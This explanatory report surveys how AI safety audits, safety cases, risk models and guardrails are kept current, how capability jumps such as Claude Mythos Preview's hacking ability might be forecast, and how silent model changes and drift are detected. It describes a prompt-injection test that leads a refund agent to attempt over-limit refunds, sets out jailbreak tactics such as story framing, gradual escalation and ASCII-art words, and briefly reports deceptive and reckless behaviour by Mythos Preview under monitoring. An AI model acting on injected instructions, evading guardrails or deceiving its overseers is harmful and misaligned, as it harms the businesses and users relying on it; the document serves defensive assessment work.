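Under a legal trigger, an assessment stands until someone shows that a change was large enough to reopen it. Some researchers would reverse this default, so that a conclusion that a model is safe applies to a stated configuration for a stated period and lapses unless someone confirms that its assumptions still hold. US federal agencies once put termination dates on authorisations, which worked in a similar way. The newer proposals also tie each conclusion to its own stated conditions.

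### An audit with conditions attached

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, apply this idea to outside audits of the companies that train the most advanced models. They warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust the model and the software around it, and people start using it differently. An auditor would therefore record the conditions on which each conclusion rests, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the deployment pathway (how the model reaches its users). The auditor would also state in advance which changes call for a new evaluation. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until a review was complete.

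Suppose an auditor concludes that version 5 of a model gives little help with computer break-ins when people use it on the developer's website with the cyber filter on. The developer then offers version 5 to security firms through a direct connection, with the filter off. A capability trigger might not fire, because nobody has retrained the model. But the auditor's conclusion does not cover these customers, because their safety configuration and deployment pathway are different.

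Brundage and colleagues would match the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes, as NIST does for cyber controls. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happened. Software would monitor the model's behaviour and settings continuously. Aviation already has a version of conditional approval, since an organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change must seek an amendment to its certificate. But AI companies change their products far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should reopen a certification. Expiring certificates don't settle the dispute about material changes, but the developer no longer gains from delay, because it holds a downgraded certificate instead of a valid one while the dispute continues.

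The proposal also depends on auditors finding out that a condition has failed. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the best that current AI audits achieve, an auditor tests a system for a few weeks and mostly trusts the company's statements. At the second, the auditor works for months and checks that the tested model is the one customers get. Auditors would watch closely enough for certificates to degrade automatically after a material change only at the third level and above. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. Until auditors reach it, a conditional certificate relies heavily on the developer to report its own changes. A short fixed expiry date matters most for audits at the first two levels, because it takes effect whether or not the developer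 reports anything.

### Four ways to keep a conclusion current

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out a framework for deciding whether an AI system may operate and for how long. The framework separates four activities that people often group as continuous assurance: calendar-based review, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenge and event-triggered reassessment.

Srivastava illustrates the framework with an invented customer-service agent that can start refunds up to a limit. Testers first hide instructions in a note that the agent retrieves, and in 3 of 20 attempts the agent tries to pay a refund above the limit. The company then adds a check on its own server that rejects such refunds whatever the model writes. A separate team forces 60 attempts, and none succeeds. The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from zero to 6%, which is within the 10% maximum the company had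 set beforehand for a small pilot. An earlier round of 25 attempts without a failure was not enough because its interval ran up to 13.7%.

A calendar-based review checks whether the evidence and the permission to operate have expired. Srivastava suggests that permission should last at most 90 days for the systems that most need watching and at most a year for those that need it least. The review would catch a test result that nobody has looked at for months, but it produces no new evidence about the agent and can't detect a change made the day after the review.

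Continuous monitoring shows whether a signal, such as the daily number of attempted over-limit refunds, has crossed a threshold the company set in advance. It does not show that the safeguards work, because a quiet month may only mean that nobody attacked. If the company does not monitor a route to harm, Srivastava classes that route as unresolved, however quiet it seems.

In a scheduled challenge, staff cause failures on purpose. They might force an over-limit refund, disconnect a component, or plant an error to see whether the human reviewer notices. This shows whether safeguards and monitors still work under the conditions staff thought to create. It provides little evidence about other conditions, and a few drills leave a lot of doubt. In Srivastava's example, all ten monitoring drills succeed, but the true success rate could still be as low as 69%.

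Event-triggered reassessment checks whether particular evidence still holds after a recorded component changes, an incident occurs, a threshold is crossed or the agent is allowed to do more. It works only if somebody notices the event and the company's records correctly list what each piece of evidence depends on.

Srivastava proposes keeping these records in a register that links each test result to the model, instructions, tools, permissions and other components in place at the time. When a component changes, the effect on a result depends on the size of the change and on how much the result relies on that component.

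| How much the result relies on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the result still holds. A result marked for retest can support the existing permission until a deadline, but it can't justify giving the agent new powers. If a result becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again. In the example, a major model change invalidates the results of the 60 refund attempts, and the person who authorised the pilot must reconsider it. A drill that measures how fast staff detect a problem does not depend on the model, so its result stands.

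The company has to make many judgements to fill in such a register. One could argue that the refund result does not depend critically on the model, since the server rejects the refund whatever the model writes. The company will waste time on retests if it lists too many dependencies and rely on stale evidence if it lists too few. The table also has the weakness of any rule that exempts small changes, because none of ten small patches to a relevant component would trigger a retest, even if they added up to a large change. Srivastava advises companies to set a limit on accumulated change but does not propose one. The dependencies in the example are illustrative, and nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions about real systems.

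### Arguments that change with the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. For the refund agent, the claim might be that no customer can obtain a refund above the limit. The evidence is the 60 failed attempts, and the assumption is that every refund passes through the server with the check. If the company later connects the agent to a second payment service, the test result is still accurate but no longer supports the claim.

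*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to keep track of such assumptions. A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. Each one gets a card recording the reasoning and assumptions behind it, so that reviewers can reopen the question when circumstances change. The cards are especially useful for doubts that somebody has dismissed. If the company dismissed the risk of a second payment route because it had only one, the next reviewer will know from the card to check whether that is still true.

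*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for safety cases that consider a system's capabilities throughout its life. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes dynamic safety cases, which take in new evidence continuously and track its versions. It also lists obstacles: data from live use could overwhelm the people who maintain the case, software struggles to revise an argument automatically when the AI's behavior changes, and the field has no common standards for managing the evidence. Developers of the largest models would need tools that do not yet exist in a reliable form.

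Risk models need the same upkeep. A risk model traces the steps from a danger to a harm and estimates how likely each step is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to build such models for advanced AI. A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks might include assumptions about how often criminals try a particular attack, how much skill each step takes, how well defences work and how much the AI helps. Participants wanted a system that records each assumption with its evidence and a confidence level, so that when a new threat report or set of usage logs arrives, the people maintaining the model can see which assumptions to recheck.

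The workshop's participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that a fixed schedule alone was not enough and that substantive changes in the evidence should prompt an update. Such changes include the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack campaign, fresh test results and the failure of a core assumption. With only a schedule, maintainers may fall behind when conditions change quickly and waste effort when they don't.

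Rechecking assumptions one at a time can mislead, however. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model's abilities tend to rise together, while most current risk models treat them as independent. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 20% chance of success once the attacker reaches it, so the whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. A new test shows that a better AI model doubles the chance at the first step. If the maintainer updates only that step, the estimate rises to 1.6%. If the AI model has doubled all three, the true figure is 6.4%.

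### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

Guardrails, the rules, filters and other controls that stop an AI system from producing forbidden material, also become less reliable with time. In June 2026, NIST announced a Gödel-based proof about them. According to NIST, it shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt, meaning a prompt written to get round the rules. Vassilev (2025), a senior scientist at NIST, gives the full argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*.

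Vassilev begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length, has unlimited computing power and applies a policy that forbids some prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make a longer one by putting a harmless sentence about the weather in front of an existing one.

Next, he considers statements of the form "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

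The guardrails appear in the proof as a checker, which accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. Suppose the checker could accept a statement of this form for a very large n. Somebody could then write a short program that searches through all the forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts such a statement, then prints the prompt it describes. If n is a million, writing down n takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 50,000. A program of about 50,020 bits would then print a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept such a statement, even though infinitely many are true.

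Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the theorem alone. The checker cannot establish how long a program must be to print a given prompt, but a guardrail has a different task, deciding whether the prompt is forbidden. The proof uses a program that goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, so it assumes some way of recognising them. A filter that blocks every prompt is also a counterexample to NIST's summary, because it is finite and lets no attack through. Such a filter is useless, but the theorem does not require guardrails to let legitimate prompts pass.

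Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a more precise result about outputs that includes this requirement. If a model can produce any finite text, a guardrail can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only if an algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the rule. An algorithm can easily check whether a text contains a particular account number, but none can decide in every case whether a program would ever delete a file. No guardrail can therefore perfectly enforce a rule against programs that would, and any guardrail that stops all of them must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

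Real systems limit the length of a prompt. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case, which assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts and that program code can be practically unlimited in size. But a length limit makes the number of possible texts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect guardrail. Compiling that list is logically possible, but it would take more work than anyone could do, because current models accept prompts as long as a shelf of books.

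Vassilev's examples of how attackers exploit ambiguity give a better reason to keep testing. The request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Attackers also hide a request in a story, build up to it over a long conversation, or draw the revealing word as a picture made of keyboard characters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. It also reports that developers have made guardrails significantly harder to get round.

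Vassilev recommends three practices. Red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission, should search constantly for new adversarial prompts. Developers should keep updating the guardrails to block those prompts. Since some attacks will still succeed, organisations should also limit the damage and prepare to recover quickly. He aims to make each new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Limits on damage can sometimes be enforced exactly. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor that checks every action of a running program, and can stop any of them, can perfectly enforce a ban on a defined set of actions. The server that rejects over-limit refunds works in much the same way.

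All of this supports regular testing of safeguards, but neither proof bears on how often to assess a model's capabilities. Both would apply to a model that never changed, and Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum for the average error rate in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a separate reason to re-examine guardrails when capabilities grow. It argues that guardrails become poorly matched to the real risks as models gain abilities and people use them in new settings. They may then let harmful behaviour through or block legitimate use.

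### Cost, false alarms and access

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A developer that bought a lowest-level audit for each of six model versions a year would pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million, so continuous access may not cost much more than frequent repetition. Brundage and colleagues expect automation and the reuse of equipment to reduce costs, but they add that auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving.

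Srivastava would keep costs down by repeating only the tests that a change affects. That helps most when the required standard is high. It takes 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%, so a company would not want to repeat them after every minor edit, such as a reworded greeting. But Srivastava lists the burden of keeping the records as unknown. Vassilev accepts that constant testing may be expensive and, in NIST's announcement, says that even partial security requires this expense. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop worried that AI evaluation and risk modelling had too few people and resources to keep up. A small deployer can at least copy the easiest part of the idea by writing the model version, the settings and an expiry date on its own approval.

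Frequent alarms are another problem, because people who receive too many stop reading them. If a company watches 100 independent signals, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, at least one will go off on about 63% of days. Brundage and colleagues advise auditors to avoid overreacting but do not explain how. Under Srivastava's more specific proposal, each signal must relate to a particular safety claim and harm, and must have a named owner. Reviewers look at the most serious risks first but also do some random checks. If there are more alarms than reviewers can handle, the company must escalate the problem to a higher authority, since "an unreviewed signal is not a monitored signal". The company can also plant errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention.

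Developers may also object to giving outsiders continuous access to their most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest that auditors work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements, and run tests in secure environments that neither side can misuse. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried such an environment, but only with small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it.

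Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured giving detailed risk information only to trusted technical bodies and sharing general findings more widely. They also suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have fixed it, because a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work may also have a reason to keep quiet. Brundage and colleagues therefore want payment arrangements that remove this dependence, and called for progress on them by the end of 2026.

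## Can jumps in capability be foreseen?

A fixed schedule with a safety buffer may be enough if developers can forecast, within a known margin of error, how much a model will improve before its next assessment. But if a dangerous ability can appear without warning, no buffer is sure to be large enough.

### Flat scores, then a jump

In 2022, Wei and co-authors defined an ability as emergent if models did no better than random guessing up to a certain size and much better beyond it, according to the survey *Emergence* (2025). They tested each model by giving it a few worked examples of a task and then a new question, without further training.

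An assessor cannot extrapolate from scores that are no better than guessing. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25% on average. If three successive models score 25%, 24% and 26%, the next might score 26% or 70%, and the earlier scores do not show which is more likely.

Schaeffer and co-authors answered in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model that gets nine digits of a ten-digit sum right scores the same as one that gets none. They argued that the same models often improve steadily when partial credit is given.

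That dispute covers only one meaning of "emergence". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes claims that an ability improves sharply with scale from claims that a model can do something nobody specifically trained it to do. An ability that nobody trained for or thought to test can surprise its developer even if it grows slowly, and an ability can improve sharply even when the developer was training for it. To show that an ability of either kind is emergent, researchers must rule out memorisation of the training data, check that simpler models lack the ability, and show that nobody could have expected it from the model's size and data. The paper calls it "incredibly difficult" to pinpoint which of a model's abilities are surprising.

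### A task with thirty steps

Models can improve steadily at each step of a task but suddenly at the task as a whole. For example, breaking into a company's network might take 30 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the break-in with probability p^30.

| Accuracy per step | Steps right out of 30, on average | Chance of completing the task | Attempts needed per success, on average |
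|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% | 808 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% | 1.4 |

An evaluator who counts only completed break-ins and gives the weakest of these models 100 attempts has about an 88% chance of seeing no successes. The strongest model succeeds in about three out of four attempts. An evaluator who counts correct steps sees the number rise gradually, from 24 for the weakest model to 29.7 for the strongest.

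Schaeffer and co-authors' argument therefore gives forecasters good reason to measure success on individual steps. It is less reassuring about risk, because a company loses little if an attacker gets 27 steps right and then fails, but loses its data if the whole break-in succeeds.

Costs can make the change in risk even more abrupt. If each attempt costs a criminal $200 and a successful break-in brings in $3,000, a model with a success rate of about 4% brings in an average of $127 per attempt, less than the attempt costs. At about 21%, it brings in $644. The criminal breaks even when accuracy per step reaches about 91.4%, so an improvement from 91% to 92% could turn an attack that nobody bothers with into one that many people run every day. Releases have a similar effect, because a model may improve gradually over months of training but its customers get all of the improvement on one day.

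Measuring how often a model gets individual steps right makes a forecast possible, but the forecast may be too imprecise to be useful. A developer might correctly predict that its next model will get 95% of steps right, give or take two percentage points. The model's success rate on the whole task could then be anywhere between 11% and 40%.

Real tasks also don't fit the formula exactly, because models can notice a mistake and go back, which raises their chances, and because steps differ in difficulty. Suppose a model does 29 of 30 steps perfectly and cannot do the last one at all. It averages 97% per step but never completes the task. If a later model learns that step, the success rate goes from zero to 100%, while average accuracy rises by only three points. In that case the jump is real, and the partial-credit metric hides it.

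### Forecasting methods and their errors

Several research groups have tried to predict when a flat score will start to rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two methods from 2024. In one, Chen and co-authors estimate the pretraining loss that a larger model will reach, then convert it into a task score with a small neural network fitted to existing models. The survey reports better forecasts across various benchmarks. But the network can learn the conversion only if some existing models can already do the task, so the method is better at predicting how far an ability will grow than when it will first appear. It also depends on loss, which, as Kaplan objected, leaves out gains from reinforcement learning.

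Snell and co-authors fine-tune small models on the task itself. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller size than ordinary ones. The researchers fit a curve, which they call an emergence law, to this shift and use it to estimate when an ordinary model will acquire the ability. On benchmarks where others had already reported emergence, they could anticipate it up to four times earlier than with traditional methods. The method is awkward to use for a dangerous ability, because the developer would have to collect working examples of, say, attack code and train a model on them. The researchers also compared two versions of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, and found that abilities appeared earlier with better training data. A forecast based on size alone will therefore be late if the developer has also improved its data.

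Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside models during training for warning signs of induction, the ability to continue a pattern that has appeared before. After reading the name "Agnes Varga" once, a model with induction predicts "Varga" the next time "Agnes" appears. Howe trained 30 small language models with identical settings except for the random numbers they started from. The best published method would have predicted that all 30 would acquire induction at the same time. Induction relies on a simpler component that lets the model look back at the previous token, and Howe recorded when this component formed in each model.

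Models that formed the component early almost always learned induction early. The rank correlation was 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995), where 1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly. The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. In a 100-day run that would be 15 days, about half the month that Anthropic previously allowed itself for a full assessment.

Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which the component was useful in itself but the models could not acquire induction. The component formed and gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter rule, which required a combination of signs from the mechanism behind induction, gave no false alarms in either kind of language. Howe fixed each prediction before the data existed, so the results are more credible than a curve fitted afterwards. But they apply only to small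 models and to named abilities whose precursors researchers already know. Hacking is a much broader skill than induction, and a developer would first have to discover which components come before it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release, largely because of its hacking ability. It gave the model and $100 million in usage credits to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The members included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

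Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these hacking skills. They followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. The difference matters because a model can learn much of what an attacker needs from ordinary programming, such as tracing a crash to an error in how a program uses memory. A developer that improves a model's programming should expect its hacking to improve as well, even if nobody intends it.

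Hacking was also a widely recognized danger. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested AI models for it since 2023 and kept making its tests harder. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. That pattern would be expected, because small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task. The institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, so people disagreed about the size of the step.

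Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the size of Mythos Preview's jump from public evidence. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (1 to 5 months). A developer that tested every six months and relied on the trend would have needed a margin of about 13 months of ordinary progress (six for the time between tests and seven for the jump), or 19 months at the upper end of the estimate.

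Most of the benchmarks in the index measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI gives two reasons why some early comparisons found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. First, some evaluators had tested a version of Mythos Preview from partway through development, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, whereas the April version was much stronger. Second, models were already scoring close to the maximum on many of the tests, and Mythos Preview scored 100% on one of them, Cybench. An assessor who tested the earlier version, or who used those tests on the April version, could easily have concluded that nothing unusual had happened.

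Anthropic's own staff had the same difficulty. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model a "step-change" in exploit development but admit that when Anthropic announced it, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure its ability. Two harder benchmarks came out within weeks.

ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. It gives credit for 16 separate capabilities on the way to a complete attack, so it can show progress that a pass-or-fail test would miss. All the models could trigger the flaws. Only models since Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from earlier in 2026, got any further, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox, a barrier that stops an attacker from using a flaw in V8 to reach the rest of the browser. Mythos Preview gained full control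 of V8 with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this even once on the standard set-up, although one did it twice with its own scaffold. The sandbox looks like the hard last step in the earlier example. Partial credit would have shown that models were getting closer to escaping it, but would not have shown which model would succeed.

ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. If every attack took 30 equally hard steps, raising the success rate per step from about 87% to 94% would be enough to produce this tenfold rise.

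Cheng and colleagues also used 12 attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold digital money. The attacks became public only after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Mythos Preview carried out all 12 in simulation. The amount that Anthropic's models could steal in these tests doubled every 1.1 months before Claude Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. Over five months, the older rate gives a 23-fold rise and the newer one a 141-fold rise. A forecast based on the older rate would have been too low by a factor of about six, even though progress looked regular throughout.

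### Finding flaws

Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. No public benchmark for this was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations reported. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget.

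Some evidence suggests that older models would have found the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security start-up, said that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than searching a whole program for one. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is probably better at finding flaws because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Measuring the gain directly would require giving an older model and Mythos Preview the same unexamined code and the same budget.

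If older models could already find these flaws, the surge in April came partly from a jump in spending. A developer can't forecast that spending from its own training runs, because other people decide how much to pay for searching.

### A jump in time or in size?

In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz disputes that Mythos Preview broke the trend, arguing that the model is about as capable as one would expect given its larger size and the time since earlier models. But he regards the renewed ability to build larger models as a break in trend, and he thinks hacking ability has now crossed a dangerous threshold.

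On this account, whether anyone could have foreseen the jump depends on what they knew. Anthropic chose the model's size before training began, so it could have expected a larger gain than usual. A bank or regulator that knew only the dates of earlier releases would have extrapolated the past trend and misjudged the timing by months. An outside body that sets review dates therefore needs to know about planned training runs as well as past scores.

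Google DeepMind gave a similar explanation for one of its models in October 2026. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that Gemini 4 Argon scored above the steady upward trend in the company's internal capability index, and that the company credited this to more computation and organisational investment. Google could have known about both in advance. The explanation would be more convincing if Google had published a forecast for the model before training it, since a company can explain almost any surprise afterwards by pointing to some extra investment.

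The company was mainly addressing a different worry, that AI might speed up AI research so much that past trends become useless. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, and reports that AI now automates some components but people remain involved. About six weeks later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

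Both statements could be true, although they are in tension. AI may do more and more of the research while each further gain becomes harder to achieve. The index would rise steadily for as long as these two effects cancelled out. Forecasters can't tell from the index alone when that balance is about to end, so Google's figures on how much of the research AI does are a useful second indicator.

An index can also stay fairly steady while one ability jumps. If an index averages 20 tests and a new model gains 40 points on the hacking test alone, the index rises by two points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a milder real example from Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Someone who assessed only the overall leader would have missed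 the model that was better at software engineering.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

The cases above mix together forecasts of average progress, forecasts of a particular dangerous ability, and the problem of noticing an ability that nobody tests for. Good results on one are weak evidence of good results on the others.

Developers could find out whether average progress is predictable by recording a forecast before each training run and publishing it with the result. Each forecast would give a range that the developer expects to contain the model's score 90% of the time. Even ten forecasts would be informative, because if the ranges captured only 60% of results, there would be about a 5% chance that nine or more of the ten contained the score. A record of accurate forecasts would justify setting review dates by the trend, as long as it included years in which training methods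 changed. If scores often landed above the forecast range, the schedule would need a larger margin or should be replaced by a capability trigger.

To forecast a danger such as exploit development, a forecaster needs a test that scores each stage of an attack and is still too hard for current models. Evaluators would run it on each new model, and on versions saved during training, then predict the next model's score at every stage. If these predictions are no more accurate than simply extending the trend by date, the extra measurements provide no extra warning. ExploitBench makes such a study possible for attacks on browsers, though it arrived too late to show whether anyone could have predicted Mythos Preview's escape from the sandbox. Howe's method would need a comparable test on large models. Evaluators would have to define the alarm in advance and count false alarms as well as misses.

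Forecasting can't help with an ability that nobody tests for, because there is no score to extrapolate. However, a developer could measure how long such an ability goes unnoticed by keeping its old models and running every new test on them. If a test written in 2027 shows that a model from 2025 already had some dangerous skill, the skill went unnoticed for about two years. Cheng and colleagues' tests of older Claude models suggest a short delay for exploit development, since Opus 4.6 had little of the ability. The evidence from curl and AISLE suggests a longer delay for finding flaws.

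Monitoring models in use may shorten the delay. Before giving an early version of Mythos Preview wider use inside the company, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. But the most concerning behaviour appeared later, while staff were using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic had worried about long tasks on networked computers, which were hard to reproduce in a test. This evidence is about reckless and deceptive behaviour, so it is only indirectly relevant to hidden skills.

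A more direct experiment would be to secretly train a model in an unusual skill and give the model to two teams. One would run the standard tests, and the other would give it varied work for a month and read the records. If the second team found the skill far more often, developers would have good reason to spend more on monitored use before release. If neither team found it, even a recent assessment that found nothing would be weak evidence that a model lacks abilities outside the test list.

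## Can users and auditors tell when a model has changed?

A developer knows when it has trained a new model, but the bank with the customer-service assistant may not. The bank can apply its rule to reassess after a significant change only if the developer reports the change or the bank's staff detect it, for example by comparing the assistant's answers over time. A legal duty to report changes helps only if the developer notices the change and considers it large enough to report.

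### What a version number covers

A silent update can change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or the instructions, filters and software around them. A customer can limit the problem by pinning the model, which means requesting an exact version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer one. Pinning should keep the weights the same, but it protects much less against changes to the instructions, filters and software.

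| Part of the service | Example of a change | Does pinning the model prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training makes answers more agreeable | Yes, until the provider retires the version |
| System instructions | The provider asks for shorter answers | Only if the customer writes all the instructions |
| Safety filters | The provider blocks more questions about medicines | Not if the filter is separate from the model |
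| Numerical precision | The provider stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 to save money | Only if the provider treats this as a new version |
| Serving software | New code for choosing the next word contains a fault | No |
| Routing | Some requests go to servers with a different set-up, or to another model | Not reliably |

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its models had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes to the product around the models. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long a model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On 26 March, it introduced a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it told the models to keep final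 answers under about 100 words unless the task required more, and a later test linked this instruction to a 3% drop in performance.

Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. A company could therefore have specified the exact model its programmers used and still received worse code through Claude Code. Anthropic had explained the first change to users in the product, but it could not have announced the fault of 26 March because it didn't know about it. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

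### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of drift, compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. The researchers gave each version the same questions on eight tasks, with randomness set low. They measured how much could change for a customer who used only the general model name, without a date. They did not detect an unannounced update, because OpenAI offered both versions under their dates.

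| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Correctly counts "happy numbers", defined by a rule about their digits | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Directly answers sensitive questions it should decline | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Writes code that runs and passes its tests as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
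| Writes code that passes once extra text is removed | 52.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

On the other tasks, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in an opinion survey in March but only 22.1% in June. It improved from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that required several searches, and by about two percentage points on visual puzzles.

The coding results show why a single score can mislead. GPT-4 wrote more correct programs in June than in March, but in June it wrapped them in formatting marks that stopped them from running. A customer whose software ran the code directly would have seen performance fall sharply, while one whose software removed the marks first would have seen it improve.

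Averages can hide changes too. GPT-4's score on a US medical exam fell by 4.2 percentage points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. As many as 8.2% of all its answers may have gone from right to wrong, in which case answers that went from wrong to right would have offset about half of the loss. Randomness explains only some of such changes. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of its answers to an opinion survey changed, whereas repeating the survey on a single version changed 2.8% of them in March and 7.0% in June.

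### A test with only one right answer

The prime-number result drew the most attention and the best criticism. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported figures from the study's first version, in which GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases neither version carried out the divisions needed to find the answer. OpenAI had changed which way the model guessed, and the test gave no evidence that the model had lost an ability.

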